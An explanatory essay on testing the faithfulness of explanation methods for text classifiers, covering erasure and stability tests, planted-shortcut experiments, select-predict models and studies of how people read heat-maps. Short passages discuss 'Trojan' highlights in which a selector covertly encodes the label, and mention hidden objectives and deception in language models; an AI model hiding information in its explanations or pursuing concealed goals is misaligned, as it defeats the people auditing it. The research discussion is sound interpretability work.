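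Shanklin and colleagues' framework makes researchers state choices that most leave unstated, but it covers only tests that compare a fixed model's outputs. It defines faithfulness as accuracy about the model's behaviour, while Jacovi and Goldberg's definition concerns the model's reasoning process. Any measure that fits the framework gives an explanation the same score for the digit program as for the subtraction program, because the two programs' outputs never differ. They acknowledge that someone could instead require an explanation to match the model's internal computation, and treat this as a rival conception of faithfulness. An auditor who holds that conception would need evidence from inside the program.

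## Why can a test refute an explanation method but not certify it?

One failed test can show that an explanation method isn't always faithful, but passing the test doesn't show that it is. This follows from the four corollaries that Jacovi and Goldberg draw from their three assumptions. Three give conditions under which an explanation or method is unfaithful, such as explaining similar inputs with similar outputs differently, but they don't imply that it is faithful when those conditions are absent. The fourth is only that heat-maps can be faithful "under certain circumstances".

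A test of this kind relies on the following argument:

1. If the method is faithful, it passes the test on every input.
2. The method fails on this input.
3. Therefore, the method isn't faithful.

Passing a test does not show that an explanation method is faithful, because unfaithful methods can pass too. For example, a method that always highlights the most emotional word in a review ignores the classifier completely. It would still do well on a stability test, because it usually gives similar highlights for similar reviews.

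Jacovi and Goldberg note that proving a method faithful could require checking the entire input space. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, there are about 6 × 10⁴⁴ possible ten-word texts. Even checking all of them wouldn't be enough, because each test checks only one consequence of faithfulness. The rule about last digits agrees with the subtraction program on every whole number, but it describes a different procedure. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) makes the same point about language models. A model's answer may match what its intermediate steps imply even when the model took a shortcut straight from the input to the answer.

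### When the fault lies with the test

A failure is also less conclusive than it seems, because the first line of the argument is true only if the test's assumption holds. If the assumption is false, a faithful method can fail. A failure therefore shows that either the method is unfaithful or the assumption is false, and a researcher needs some other reason to blame the method.

*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) argues that researchers often blame the explanation method too quickly. One example is a stability test by Sinha and colleagues, who replaced words in a text while keeping its meaning roughly the same and the model's label unchanged. Changing under 10% of the words on average reduced the rank correlation between the old and new heat-maps by over 20%. Sinha and colleagues concluded that LIME and another popular method were fragile. Ju and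 colleagues reply that the model's reasoning may have changed, in which case the heat-map should change too.

To show that this can happen, they needed a model whose reasoning they could observe without an explanation method. They trained a select-predict model that passed 20% of the words in a film-review sentence to its second component. They then searched for rewordings that kept the label but changed the selected words as much as possible. If the new selection doesn't overlap with the original, even counting synonyms as the same word, a faithful highlight has to change completely. They found such a rewording for 31.8% of the sentences when they allowed changes to 10% of the words, and for 50.5% when they allowed changes to 20%.

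These figures come from the worst rewordings Ju and colleagues could find, so ordinary rewordings probably change a model's reasoning less. But Sinha and colleagues also searched for the worst cases, so the comparison is fair.

Tests against human rationales can go wrong in a similar way. Ju and colleagues trained a BERT model to answer multiple-choice questions about a document, then deleted the questions. The model gave the same answer in 64.0% of cases. An annotator would probably mark words in the question, but a faithful explanation of this model might give those words little importance.

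In erasure tests, the result depends on how the researcher alters the text. Ju and colleagues compared three explanation methods on film reviews. Leave-one-out scores a word by deleting it. Marg replaces the word with alternatives that BERT considers likely. HEDGE scores a phrase by replacing all the *other* words with a filler symbol. Higher scores are better in every column:

| Method | Test deletes important words | Test replaces important words | Test blanks out unimportant words |
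|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each of the three methods scores best on the test that most resembles it, so a researcher could make any of them look best by choosing the test. Ju and colleagues conclude that nobody should use such tests to compare methods. That seems too strong, because someone who wants to know which words change the output when deleted can still use the deletion test. But a worse score on that test isn't enough to show that Marg is less faithful than leave-one-out.

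### What a run of passes is worth

Lyu and colleagues accept that passing tests can't prove a method faithful, but say that the more tests it passes, the more confidence people can have in it. For a single test, we can calculate how much confidence a run of passes justifies. If a method fails on a share *p* of inputs, the chance that it passes on *n* inputs chosen at random is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 1% and *n* at 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. So if a method passes on all 300 random inputs, a researcher can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. To lower the bound to 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 passes with no failures.

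The bound applies only to that test and to inputs from the same source. Suppose one review in 1,000 mentions Iran, and a method gives a misleading highlight for each of them. The chance that 300 random reviews include none of these is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. The method would probably get a perfect score, even though the reviews that mention Iran may be the ones that most need a faithful explanation.

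By the same calculation, a single failure can matter little in practice. If the method passes on 299 of the 300 inputs, it isn't faithful on every input, but the bound on its failure rate rises only from about 1% to 1.6%. When researchers search for a failure, as Sinha and colleagues did, finding one reveals even less about how often the method fails on ordinary texts.

Passing a test is no evidence for an explanation if a false explanation would also have passed. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) therefore require that a check be able to refute the explanation. A natural language autoencoder consists of two networks adapted from the language model under study. One turns part of the model's internal state into an English description, and the other produces a reconstruction of the state from that description. Training rewards descriptions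 that make the reconstruction accurate.

Šekrst and Geld imagine a description of a model's state with two claims in it, that the state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. A second network that reconstructs the state from this description may need only the list of words. The reconstruction might be just as good if the claim about bad news were replaced with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class. An accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't confirm the description's account of the state's role.

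They contrast this with an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues on the language model Claude Haiku 3.5. The model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the proposed explanation was that it represented Texas internally before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced the internal feature for Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the explanation had been wrong, the answer probably wouldn't have changed this way. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that the experiment is limited because the researchers identified these features with the help of a second network trained to imitate the model.

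### Does every method have to fail somewhere?

Jacovi and Goldberg expect that researchers will always find counter-examples to an explanation method's faithfulness. They argue that an explanation only approximates the model's reasoning, so it must lose information. They conclude that the two will deviate on some inputs "by the pigeonhole principle."

There are more possible reasoning processes than possible explanations, so by the pigeonhole principle, some different processes must share an explanation. For example, a ten-word review has only ten possible one-word highlights, but there are far more than ten ways to process it.

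Suppose one classifier responds only to the word "Iran", while another responds to the name of any country in the Middle East. The highlight "Iran" can be accurate for both, although it doesn't distinguish them. The argument that the highlight is wrong therefore works only if a faithful explanation must identify the reasoning process completely.

If only what an explanation states has to be true, it can leave out information without being wrong. The last-digit rule omits how the digit program finds and compares the digit, but it isn't wrong about any number. Sun more carefully calls explanations simplified and "potentially imprecise" approximations.

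There is a better argument that heat-maps in particular will fail. In the example of the dull and tedious film, the classifier gave "negative" a probability of 0.95 with both words, 0.94 with either word alone, and 0.10 with neither. Suppose a heat-map has to predict these four outputs by adding the scores of the words present to a starting value. Its predictions for "both" and "neither" must then add up to the same total as its predictions for the two single words. The classifier's outputs add up to 1.05 for the first pair and 1.88 for the second. The four errors have to make up the difference of 0.83, so at least one prediction must be wrong by at least 0.83/4, or about 0.21.

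Neural networks often combine words in ways like this, so a heat-map used to predict what happens when words are removed will usually be wrong in some cases. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's conclusion only for this kind of explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg consider strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" that researchers will probably never find, so they ask for degrees of faithfulness instead. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or for some kinds of input but not others. They leave it to other researchers to define these degrees formally. One candidate is the failure rate on a specified test and set of inputs, but somebody still has to decide what rate is low enough for each use. A developer looking for bugs can tolerate more misleading highlights than a defence lawyer can.

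### Models with planted shortcuts

Researchers can get better positive evidence by setting up part of a model's reasoning themselves. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) did this by inserting made-up words into real texts and using those words to set the labels. In the simplest version, one made-up word meant label 0 and another meant label 1. In a harder version, both words appeared and their order determined the label. In a third, the word that indicated the label counted only if another made-up word was also present.

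They added these altered texts to the ordinary training data, making it 20% larger, and trained an LSTM and a BERT classifier on the mixture. To check that the classifiers had learned the shortcut, they tested them on new texts containing made-up words. The classifiers labelled at least 99.7% of these texts correctly. Classifiers trained only on the original data got 50%, so the rest of the text did not help predict the label. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points.

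A faithful heat-map should therefore rank the made-up words highest. Precision is the share of the top-ranked words that belong to the shortcut, counting only the top word for a one-word shortcut and the top two for a pair. The table gives some of the results for SST2, a set of film-review sentences:

| Method | LSTM, one word | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, one word | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
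| Gradient length | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.77 |

The gradient for a word is a list of numbers, one for each number in its embedding. The first method treats this list as a vector and uses its length. Gradient × input multiplies each number by the corresponding number in the embedding and adds the results.

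Gradient length is the best of the three for BERT but finds only about half of an ordered pair for the LSTM. Gradient × input shows the opposite pattern. It is perfect on the LSTM's one-word shortcut in all three datasets, but on long film reviews its precision falls to 0.35 when the shortcut needs a second word for context. A developer who tested it only on the LSTM's one-word shortcut would have missed this drop.

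Small choices within a method matter too. If the gradient method averages the numbers instead of measuring their length, its precision on BERT's one-word shortcut falls from 0.99 to about 0.4. Bastings and colleagues think that this explains a poor result from Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who used the average and found planted words only 12–13% of the time. That result counts against one way of using gradients, but not against gradients in general. (Bastings and colleagues trained each classifier only once, so small differences in their results may be due to chance.)

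### Forcing the model to use the planted words

Planting a feature in the data isn't enough to test an explanation method if the model can ignore that feature. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) examined an earlier dataset of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the animal. The dataset's creators had said that a correct explanation should focus only on the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a model trained on these pictures could also classify the animals accurately without the background, so an explanation that pointed to the animal could have been right.

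They avoided this problem by randomly assigning new labels to a set of beer reviews, then changing every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews now labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. Only these articles now indicated the label. The trained classifiers got more than 97% of the 1,000 test reviews right, which a classifier that ignored the articles would have practically no chance of doing.

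If attention showed which words the classifier used, nearly all the weight should have been on the articles. In the first classifier, the articles made up 7.9% of the words and got 8.6% of the weight. Over 11 training runs, they got an average of 10.3%. This is strong evidence against displaying these weights as a heat map of words, but the weights may still identify which of the bidirectional LSTM's hidden states mattered.

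In another version, only the articles in the first half of each review indicated the label. One classifier passed the test by putting all its attention on those articles. Zhou and colleagues then trained the same design ten more times. Over the 11 runs, the informative articles got an average of 15.9% of the attention, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points. One trained classifier's pass therefore didn't show that attention would work for another classifier of the same design.

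Select-predict models did much better. When all the articles indicated the label, their highlights were nearly as good as possible. When only half of them did, the models still selected almost only articles, but they sometimes missed informative ones and included useless ones. These errors were worse in models trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. Readers of a highlight that included useless articles would wrongly think those articles had influenced the label.

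### How far success carries over

Lyu and colleagues call tests with planted features largely a sanity check, and the results support this caution. Methods that succeeded on one planted shortcut often didn't succeed on a slightly harder one, or when the model was BERT instead of an LSTM.

Ordinary models probably also differ from models trained with a planted word in how many cues they use. The planted word determines the label perfectly, so an explanation method only has to find that one cue. A model trained on real reviews may combine dozens of weak cues, and several of them may be enough on their own. Planted-word tests provide little evidence of whether a method can describe such a model.

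A method's success on a test carries over best when a developer suspects a similar shortcut in a similar model. Bastings and colleagues mention BERT classifiers that learned to rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10" in the text of film reviews and largely ignored the rest. This shortcut is several words in a fixed order, much like their ordered pair. Gradient length's high precision on BERT is therefore a decent reason to use it to look for such ratings, but not to trust it on a model that responds to sarcasm.

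Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before using an explanation method on the model of interest. Developers would train similar models that must use a known feature, then check whether the method finds it. This can rule out bad methods with little effort. But if a method passes and then finds nothing suspicious in the real model, that model may still have a flaw of a kind nobody thought to plant. Šekrst and Geld raise the same problem for hidden objectives and deception in language models, where the only known cases are ones that researchers planted.

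### Testing the tests

Since faithfulness measures can disagree, researchers have also tried to find out which are best. In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) proposed judging a measure by its diagnosticity, which is how often it scores a relatively faithful explanation above a random one. A measure that scores the more faithful explanation higher in 90 pairs out of 100 has a diagnosticity of 90%, while guessing would give about 50%. They found that sufficiency and comprehensiveness had higher diagnosticity than the other measures they compared and needed fewer runs of the model.

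This standard requires knowing which explanation is more faithful, but Lyu and colleagues point out that if researchers knew this, they wouldn't need the measures. Researchers usually take the "relatively faithful" explanations from established methods. If those methods delete words, they will tend to do well on measures that also delete words, for the reason Ju and colleagues gave.

Beating random explanations is also a low standard. If the established methods mostly highlight sensible words like "disappointed", a measure that only checked agreement with human rationales would score their highlights above random words. It would then get high diagnosticity even though it measures plausibility. A harder test would compare a faithful explanation with an unfaithful one that looks equally sensible.

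*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) tries to get better pairs of faithful and unfaithful explanations by editing models, which gives independent evidence of what an answer depends on. It also extends diagnosticity to free-text explanations. For example, suppose a model correctly answers that Rihanna isn't a researcher because it represents her as a singer. A good measure should prefer a faithful explanation that mentions she is a singer to an unfaithful one about how many albums she has sold. This approach is less circular than relying on established explanation methods, but it assumes that the edit changed the model's reasoning in the intended way.

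A measure can reliably distinguish two models and still rank them in the wrong order. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tested several measures of whether a language model's written reasoning is faithful, using two models that an external criterion had already ranked. Every measure found a statistically significant difference between the models, but one ranked them in the opposite order to the criterion. That measure blocks attention to test whether the written reasoning is necessary for the answer. Either the measure or the criterion could be wrong. The researchers relied mainly on gradient-based measures, which had agreed with the criterion, but the case for this choice depends on the criterion being right.

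## How do people read a highlight as a cause?

A faithful highlight can still mislead people, because they assume a purpose behind it. Jacovi and Goldberg made this argument in their 2021 journal paper on social attribution. A reader may take the highlighted words as a summary that the model worked from, or as evidence for an output it had already reached. The models best known for faithful highlights don't guarantee that either reading is correct. Jacovi and Goldberg didn't test their argument on readers, and later experiments have tested only part of it.

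### Why select-predict highlights counted as faithful

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, proposed a select-predict model that became the standard design for text. Its selector reads the whole text *x* and outputs a highlight, and its predictor labels the text from the highlighted words alone:

*m*(*x*) = *m*ₚ(*m*ₛ(*x*) ⊙ *x*)

Here *m*ₛ is the selector, *m*ₚ is the predictor, and ⊙ blanks out every word that isn't highlighted. The training data contains no human rationales, so the selector has to learn from the labels which words to pass on. Training also favours short highlights made of neighbouring words.

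Researchers called these highlights faithful because the predictor received nothing else. Jacovi and Goldberg accept this, but nothing explains the selector's choice of words.

Someone disputing a decision might use a highlight to argue that the model ignored an important word. A developer might use one to check whether the model selected the wrong words or made the wrong prediction from the right ones. Both assume that the selector only selects words and that the predictor makes the decision.

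### Labels hidden in the highlight

Developers usually train the selector and the predictor together and reward both when the final label is right. This training doesn't require the predictor to use what the words mean. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) describe a selector that highlights the first word if a text has one label and the last word if it has the other. The predictor could then get every label right by checking which end the word came from, even though the highlight explains nothing.

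Jacovi and Goldberg call this kind of highlight a Trojan explanation. The selector could also encode the label in its choice of tokens, such as commas for one label and full stops for the other. Or it could highlight praise in positive reviews and neutral words in the rest, so that the predictor outputs "negative" whenever it receives no praise.

To find out whether real highlights contain such information, they trained a separate classifier to predict a model's output from the string of zeros and ones, without the words. They tested three select-predict models, including FRESH (Jain et al., 2020), which trains its selector and predictor separately. The table shows the percentage of outputs the classifier predicted correctly. A dash means training didn't work.

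| Dataset | Chance | Lei and colleagues | Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019) | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 50.0 | 69.11 | – | 54.23 |
| SST-2 review sentences | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.22 |
| Product reviews | 50.0 | 60.75 | – | 58.38 |
| AG News | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.35 |
| Clinical trial reports | 33.33 | 33.45 | – | 38.88 |
| Newsgroup posts | 5.0 | – | 9.45 | 11.11 |

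Some of these results are close to chance, such as 33.45% for Lei and colleagues' model on clinical trial reports and 52.22% for FRESH on SST-2, but others are well above it. Jacovi and Goldberg say this doesn't prove that the predictor uses the pattern, only that we can't rule it out.

The string can predict the label better than chance even when the selector isn't encoding the label in it. The string has one digit per word, so it shows how long the text is and where the highlighted words are. If negative reviewers tend to give their verdict at the end, a selector that highlights the verdict will highlight the end of negative reviews. The pattern will then predict the label even if the predictor uses only the words.

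Another of their experiments helps to judge this. They predicted the models' outputs from counts of punctuation marks, capital letters and words in the highlighted text, then did the same with the full text. On AG News, counts from the highlights gave 46.83% accuracy for Lei and colleagues' model, and counts from the full articles gave 41.39%. So about three quarters of the improvement over the 25% chance rate was available without any highlight. On IMDb, counts from the full reviews gave only 51.22%, so review length probably doesn't explain the 69.11%, though the position of the opinions might. Predicting labels from the positions of human rationales would be a useful comparison, because the annotators had no predictor to send a code to.

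Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, trained a selector and predictor together on images of handwritten digits and allowed the selector to pass on only one pixel. The predictor still identified the digit 96.0% of the time. One pixel can't show what a digit looks like, so the selector must have recognised the digit and used the pixel's position as a code. The paper also proves that when this kind of training penalises each selected part, the best strategy never selects more than one, provided that the input fully determines the label and has at least as many parts to choose from as there are labels. For a review with two possible labels, the selector would need to highlight only one word.

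They suggest checking highlights with an evaluator trained on random selections, where each part of the input is kept or dropped by coin flip. This evaluator hasn't learned the selector's code, so if it can't predict the label from the highlight, the highlight probably relied on that code. Yu and colleagues tried to prevent the problem during training instead. They added a third network, trained to predict the label from the words left over, and penalised the selector when those predictions succeeded. On a review calling a beer "pretty gross", a version without the third network highlighted ". looks", "no" and "no". The full version highlighted "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing".

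The problem persists. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) show a positive beer review from which the selector chose only a full stop, though they acknowledge picking a striking example. They also trained a predictor on a random-looking 10% of each review. It labelled about 95% of the training reviews correctly, while a classifier trained on full reviews labelled only about 58% correctly from the same fragments. They conclude that the predictor had learned meaningless patterns.

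That seems right, but the predictor did much worse on new reviews, so it had partly memorised the training set. The other classifier may also have struggled simply because fragments were unfamiliar to it. The experiment shows that a predictor can learn from meaningless selections, but it doesn't measure how often finished models depend on them. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) reports that meaningless highlights are also a problem when developers build the two components from pre-trained language models.

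### A selector that decides first

Jacovi and Goldberg originally used the Iran review to illustrate a different failure, which is harder to notice because the highlight looks sensible. They suppose that developers train the selector to imitate human rationales. People wouldn't give a film's subject as a reason to call a review negative, so the selector learns not to highlight "Iran". But it can still use "Iran" to decide when to highlight "disappointed".

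An invented example shows how the predictor can learn to rely on the selector's choice of words. Suppose 100 training reviews contain "disappointed", and 60 of them are negative. Twenty of the 100 also mention Iran, and 19 of those 20 are negative. If the selector passes on "disappointed" only when the review mentions Iran, 95% of the reviews in which the predictor receives the word are negative, compared with 60% of all reviews containing it. The predictor therefore learns to output "negative" confidently whenever it receives "disappointed". The information came from "Iran", a word that the predictor never received and no highlight shows.

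Jacovi and Goldberg call this a dominant selector. A user would conclude that the model had put too much weight on "disappointed", a fairly innocent mistake, and wouldn't suspect that it treats films about Iran differently.

In a related result, Jethani and colleagues prove that joint training with a penalty for each selected input favours leaving out inputs that matter only because they determine which *other* inputs are relevant. In their example, a patient has chest pain. If a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart damage, is abnormal, heart imaging is the best guide to the patient's risk of dying. If the test is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. The selector can use the troponin result to choose which scan to pass on, without ever highlighting troponin. A doctor looking at the highlights wouldn't learn that the blood test affected every prediction.

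A highlight can also support a label so clearly that it hides how the model reached it. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a long, mixed review of a book holder that two imaginary models both label positive. One model highlights only "nice", while the other highlights a selection of the review's main points. "Nice" alone settles the label, so the selector must have already weighed the complaints about price against the praise for sturdiness, and the highlight doesn't show how. The longer highlight seems to leave the decision to the predictor, but a reader can't confirm this from the highlight, because the selector could also have chosen those points to fit a decision it had already made.

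Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) similarly argue in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* that it isn't clear what kind of interpretability, if any, these models provide.

### Lost accuracy

Jacovi and Goldberg count lost accuracy as another failure of select-predict models. On one set of film reviews, Lei and colleagues' model made 160% more errors than a comparable model that read the full text. Bastings and colleagues' 2019 model made 199% more errors on AG News but no more on a three-label version of the review sentences. FRESH made 90% more on SST-2 and no more on a reading-comprehension dataset. The underlying networks differed, so these figures don't show which method is best.

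People can mark the reasons for a decision without becoming worse at making it, but they usually read everything and decide before marking the reasons. A select-predict model has to choose a few words before its predictor processes any of the text. I think the lost accuracy is better described as a drawback than as a misleading explanation, though it does suggest that the highlights often leave out useful information.

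### Causal and social attribution

Jacovi and Goldberg use social science to explain what these failures have in common. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animation of moving shapes, and the participants described the shapes as if they had emotions and intentions. Drawing on a 2019 survey by Tim Miller, Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two parts of explaining behaviour. Causal attribution means identifying the chain of causes that led to the behaviour. Social attribution means interpreting it in terms of beliefs, goals or intentions, as in "she drank the water because she was thirsty".

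People do the same with models. If a translation program keeps using masculine forms for "doctor", a user may say that it believes all doctors are men, although the program has no explicit beliefs. Jacovi and Goldberg do it too when they write of "the inherent incentive of the model to lie" about the Iran review.

In their account, faithfulness covers only causal attribution. "The selector chose these words, and the predictor used nothing else" accurately describes the causal chain in every select-predict model, including one that uses commas as a code. Readers go wrong when they add a purpose to that chain, for example by assuming that the selector was looking for the most important words.

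Names can mislead readers in the same way. Some models answer questions by assembling small networks named for the tasks they are meant to do. Subramanian and colleagues called these models unfaithful when a network didn't do what its name suggested. The diagram of such a model still correctly records which network ran when, but a reader who sees a box labelled "count" will expect that network to count.

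### What a highlight could mean

Jacovi and Goldberg list eight claims that someone could attribute to a highlight. They group six of them into two readings:

| Claim about the highlighted words | Part of the summary reading? | Part of the evidence reading? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. They support the decision | no | yes |
| 2. The selector chose them after the decision | no | yes |
| 3. They are enough to make the decision | yes | yes |
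| 4. The selector chose them regardless of the decision | yes | no |
| 5. The selector chose them before the decision | yes | no |
| 6. They include all the information behind the decision | yes | no |
| 7. Their pattern alone is enough for the predictor | no | no |
| 8. They explain nothing | no | no |

If a highlight is read as a summary, the selector shortens the text without knowing what the decision will be, much as an assistant might shorten a report for a manager. If it is read as evidence, the selector marks passages that support a decision already made. Both readings can't be right about the same highlight, because the decision comes after the selection in the first and before it in the second. Claims 7 and 8 describe the failures, which Jacovi and Goldberg think readers are unlikely to assume.

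A select-predict model nominally selects words before it predicts a label, which fits the reading of a highlight as a summary. But a selector trained on the labels can predict the label internally and then choose words to match. To be a real summariser, the selector would need to have no access to the task, and they knew of no such model.

They say that select-predict models guarantee none of the first six claims. This is slightly too strong for claim 3, because the predictor always reaches its output from the highlighted words alone. But the model can't guarantee that the *meaning* of those words was enough.

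They call an explanation method human-aligned if it is faithful and the model also behaves as people's social attribution leads them to expect. This is different from plausibility. For the Iran classifier, the highlight "Iran" is aligned if readers take it as evidence, however bad a reason they think it is. (Jacovi and Goldberg have a separate, ethical objection to making explanations plausible.)

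Alignment depends on what readers actually assume, which may vary with the task and with what they want to know. The eight claims come from reasoning about what readers could think. The list may be incomplete, because people also mark text for other purposes, such as memorising parts they might forget or pointing out something surprising.

Shanklin and colleagues also ask researchers to justify how they interpret a highlight, which is useful because a reader's first assumption isn't always reasonable.

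### Deciding before selecting

Jacovi and Goldberg propose to make the evidence reading true by changing the order. They call the result predict-select-verify:

1. The predictor reads the full text and outputs a label.
2. The selector chooses some of the words.
3. The predictor reads only those words, and the highlight is valid if it outputs the same label again.

The selector can't influence the decision, because the predictor makes it first. For the same reason, they say, the highlights can't reduce accuracy. The predictor has to handle both full texts and fragments, so they use BERT and include randomly highlighted texts in its training. That might slightly reduce accuracy on full texts, as similar training did for Hase and colleagues.

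Many highlights will pass the check, including useless ones, so the selector needs a way to choose among them. Jacovi and Goldberg base their method on the observation that people explain why one thing happened *rather than another*. "She was thirsty" explains why someone drank water instead of nothing, but not why she drank water instead of tea. Philosophers call what happened the fact and the alternative the foil.

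In classification, the fact is the model's label and the foil is some other label. The user picks a foil and highlights the words they think support it. If the predictor doesn't output the foil when given only those words, the user learns that it disagrees about them. If it does output the foil, a program searches for the fewest extra words that change the output back to the original label:

*h*_c = the shortest highlight that contains *h* plus at least one more word, and for which the predictor outputs *c*

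Here *h* is the user's highlight and *c* is the original label. The extra words explain why the model output *c* rather than the foil. An automatic version can start from the longest highlight for which the predictor outputs the foil.

One of their examples comes from AG News. The headline is "Siemens Says Cellphone Flaw May Hurt Users and Its Profit", and the article says a software flaw might reduce the company's earnings. The correct label is "Business", but the model output "Sci/Tech". Without the headline, it output "Business". Adding back just "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" changed the output to "Sci/Tech" again.

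This shows a developer that the headline made the difference, but it is less clear what the single words show. The article also begins with "Siemens", and the model had labelled that text "Business", so the name can't be what makes an article "Sci/Tech". Perhaps its position or repetition mattered, or the model was so close to undecided that many words would have changed its output. A reader who sees "Siemens" highlighted will probably assume that the model associates the company with technology.

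Jacovi and Goldberg gave a handful of examples like this one, all of them model errors. They say they aim to provide a framework with guarantees, and that the highlights needn't look justified. They didn't measure whether the method helps anyone dispute a decision or find a bug.

### Enough to decide, but not the cause

Predict-select-verify guarantees that the highlighted words are enough for the model to output the same label, but not that they caused the original output.

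Suppose the predictor labels the full Iran review "negative" because of the word "Iran". It also outputs "negative" when given only "disappointed", because that word is somewhat more common in negative reviews. The highlight "disappointed" passes the check, and the evidence reading seems to hold, because the word supports the decision, the selector chose it afterwards, and it is enough on its own. Someone who takes "disappointed" to be the reason would still be wrong, just as they would be with a dominant selector. Making the decision first stops the selector from causing the output, but the highlight can still leave out the word that did.

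Jacovi and Goldberg say that the new order makes Trojan explanations and dominant selectors impossible, though they don't claim that the highlight contains all the evidence the model considered. Their claim about the new order is true of how the decision happens, but it is less reassuring about what a reader will believe.

The check can also be very easy to pass when there are only two labels. If the predictor outputs "negative" for half of all single words, then about 50 words in a 100-word negative review would each be a valid highlight on their own. Feng and colleagues found that models keep their predictions on one or two meaningless words, which suggests that this could happen in practice. Jacovi and Goldberg see that experiment as a successful use of their approach for debugging, because it revealed that the models respond strangely to fragments.

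Contrastive highlights do better because they compare two texts that differ in a few words and get different outputs. Adding "Siemens" changed the output for the article without its headline, but the word may not have mattered in the complete article. If a developer deleted it from the headline, "Cell" and "Users" would remain, and either had been enough to produce "Sci/Tech". To show that a word caused the original output, someone has to change it in the original text.

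### How readers judge coloured words

*Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi, Goldberg and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments on how people read heat-maps. The researchers showed crowd workers sentences with words shaded in different strengths of red and asked "How important (1-7) do you think the word" was to the model. The shading already shows the answer, so two equally red words should get about the same rating, whatever their other differences.

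In the main experiment, 50 people each rated one word in each of 150 sentences from English reviews. The researchers told them that a model was classifying sentiment, but the shading was random. Random shading separated the effect of the colour from the effects of the word itself, since a sensible heat-map would tend to shade words relevant to the sentiment.

Colour had by far the largest effect. But several other things also affected the ratings:

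- Ratings rose with the length of the word up to about eight letters, then fell.
- Words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
- Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than neutral ones.
- Ratings rose as people worked through the 150 sentences.
- A word's rating depended on how its colour ranked among the other words in the sentence.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking model. In another experiment, 60 people saw scores from integrated gradients, a real explanation method, displayed in three different ways. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, then used 150 Wikipedia sentences and a supposed fact-checking model, with random shading for 64 people and SHAP scores for 36. The table shows which effects were statistically significant for ordinary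 heat-maps:

| Sentences | Readers | Shading | Word length | Order of sentences | Sentiment of the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reviews | 50 | random | yes | yes | yes |
| German | 25 | random | yes | yes | not tested |
| English reviews | 60 | integrated gradients | yes | no | no |
| Wikipedia | 64 | random | yes | yes | not tested |
| Wikipedia | 36 | SHAP | yes | yes | not tested |

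Word length is the only one of these factors that had an effect every time, probably because a longer word has a larger coloured area. When Schuff and colleagues replaced the shading with a bar of fixed width above each word, the effect disappeared. They also adjusted the colours to cancel out the predicted errors. This flattened the effect of sentence order, though that effect hadn't been significant for the ordinary heat-map in the same experiment. Neither change fixed most of the other effects.

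The 2023 study mainly tested whether the colour of neighbouring words affects how important a word seems. With random shading, a dark word made the word to its right seem more important than its own colour suggested, as long as the two belonged to the same phrase, such as "New York", and the second word had a medium shade. An unrelated dark neighbour made the word seem less important. These effects were much smaller than that of the word's own colour, and two of the three significant ones only just passed the usual threshold (*p* = 0.038 and 0.049).

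With SHAP scores, the effect within a phrase came from the word on the right instead. The researchers suspect this is because SHAP scores for nearby words depend on each other. They describe the study as a proof of existence, which seems fair. It shows that neighbouring words can change how people read a heat-map, but not what effect those words would have in another setting.

### Do these experiments support the theory?

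They support its starting point, that readers don't simply take in what a heat map displays. They give much less evidence that readers attribute intentions to it. A longer word has more red on it, which could raise its rating even if the reader assumed nothing about the model's purpose.

The effect of sentiment is more relevant, because it suggests people were partly rating how important the word was to *them*. Some of their comments fit this. One person gave a red full stop only 3 out of 7 because they couldn't see why a full stop would be important. But the effect was significant in only one of the two experiments that tested it, and it could come from people's own opinions about the review, without any belief about the model's goals. The clearest case of social attribution is a single comment from one reader, who said of a faintly shaded surname that the model "probably didn't even notice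 the last name".

*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a newer study of explanations for fake-review detection, comes closer to asking people what a highlight means to them. Participants often took an explanation to be about both the AI's reasoning and the review itself, and linked the two. Most disliked highlighted words as an explanation. One asked for "a short note next to the highlights saying why they are relevant". Jacovi and Goldberg think readers otherwise supply this information themselves.

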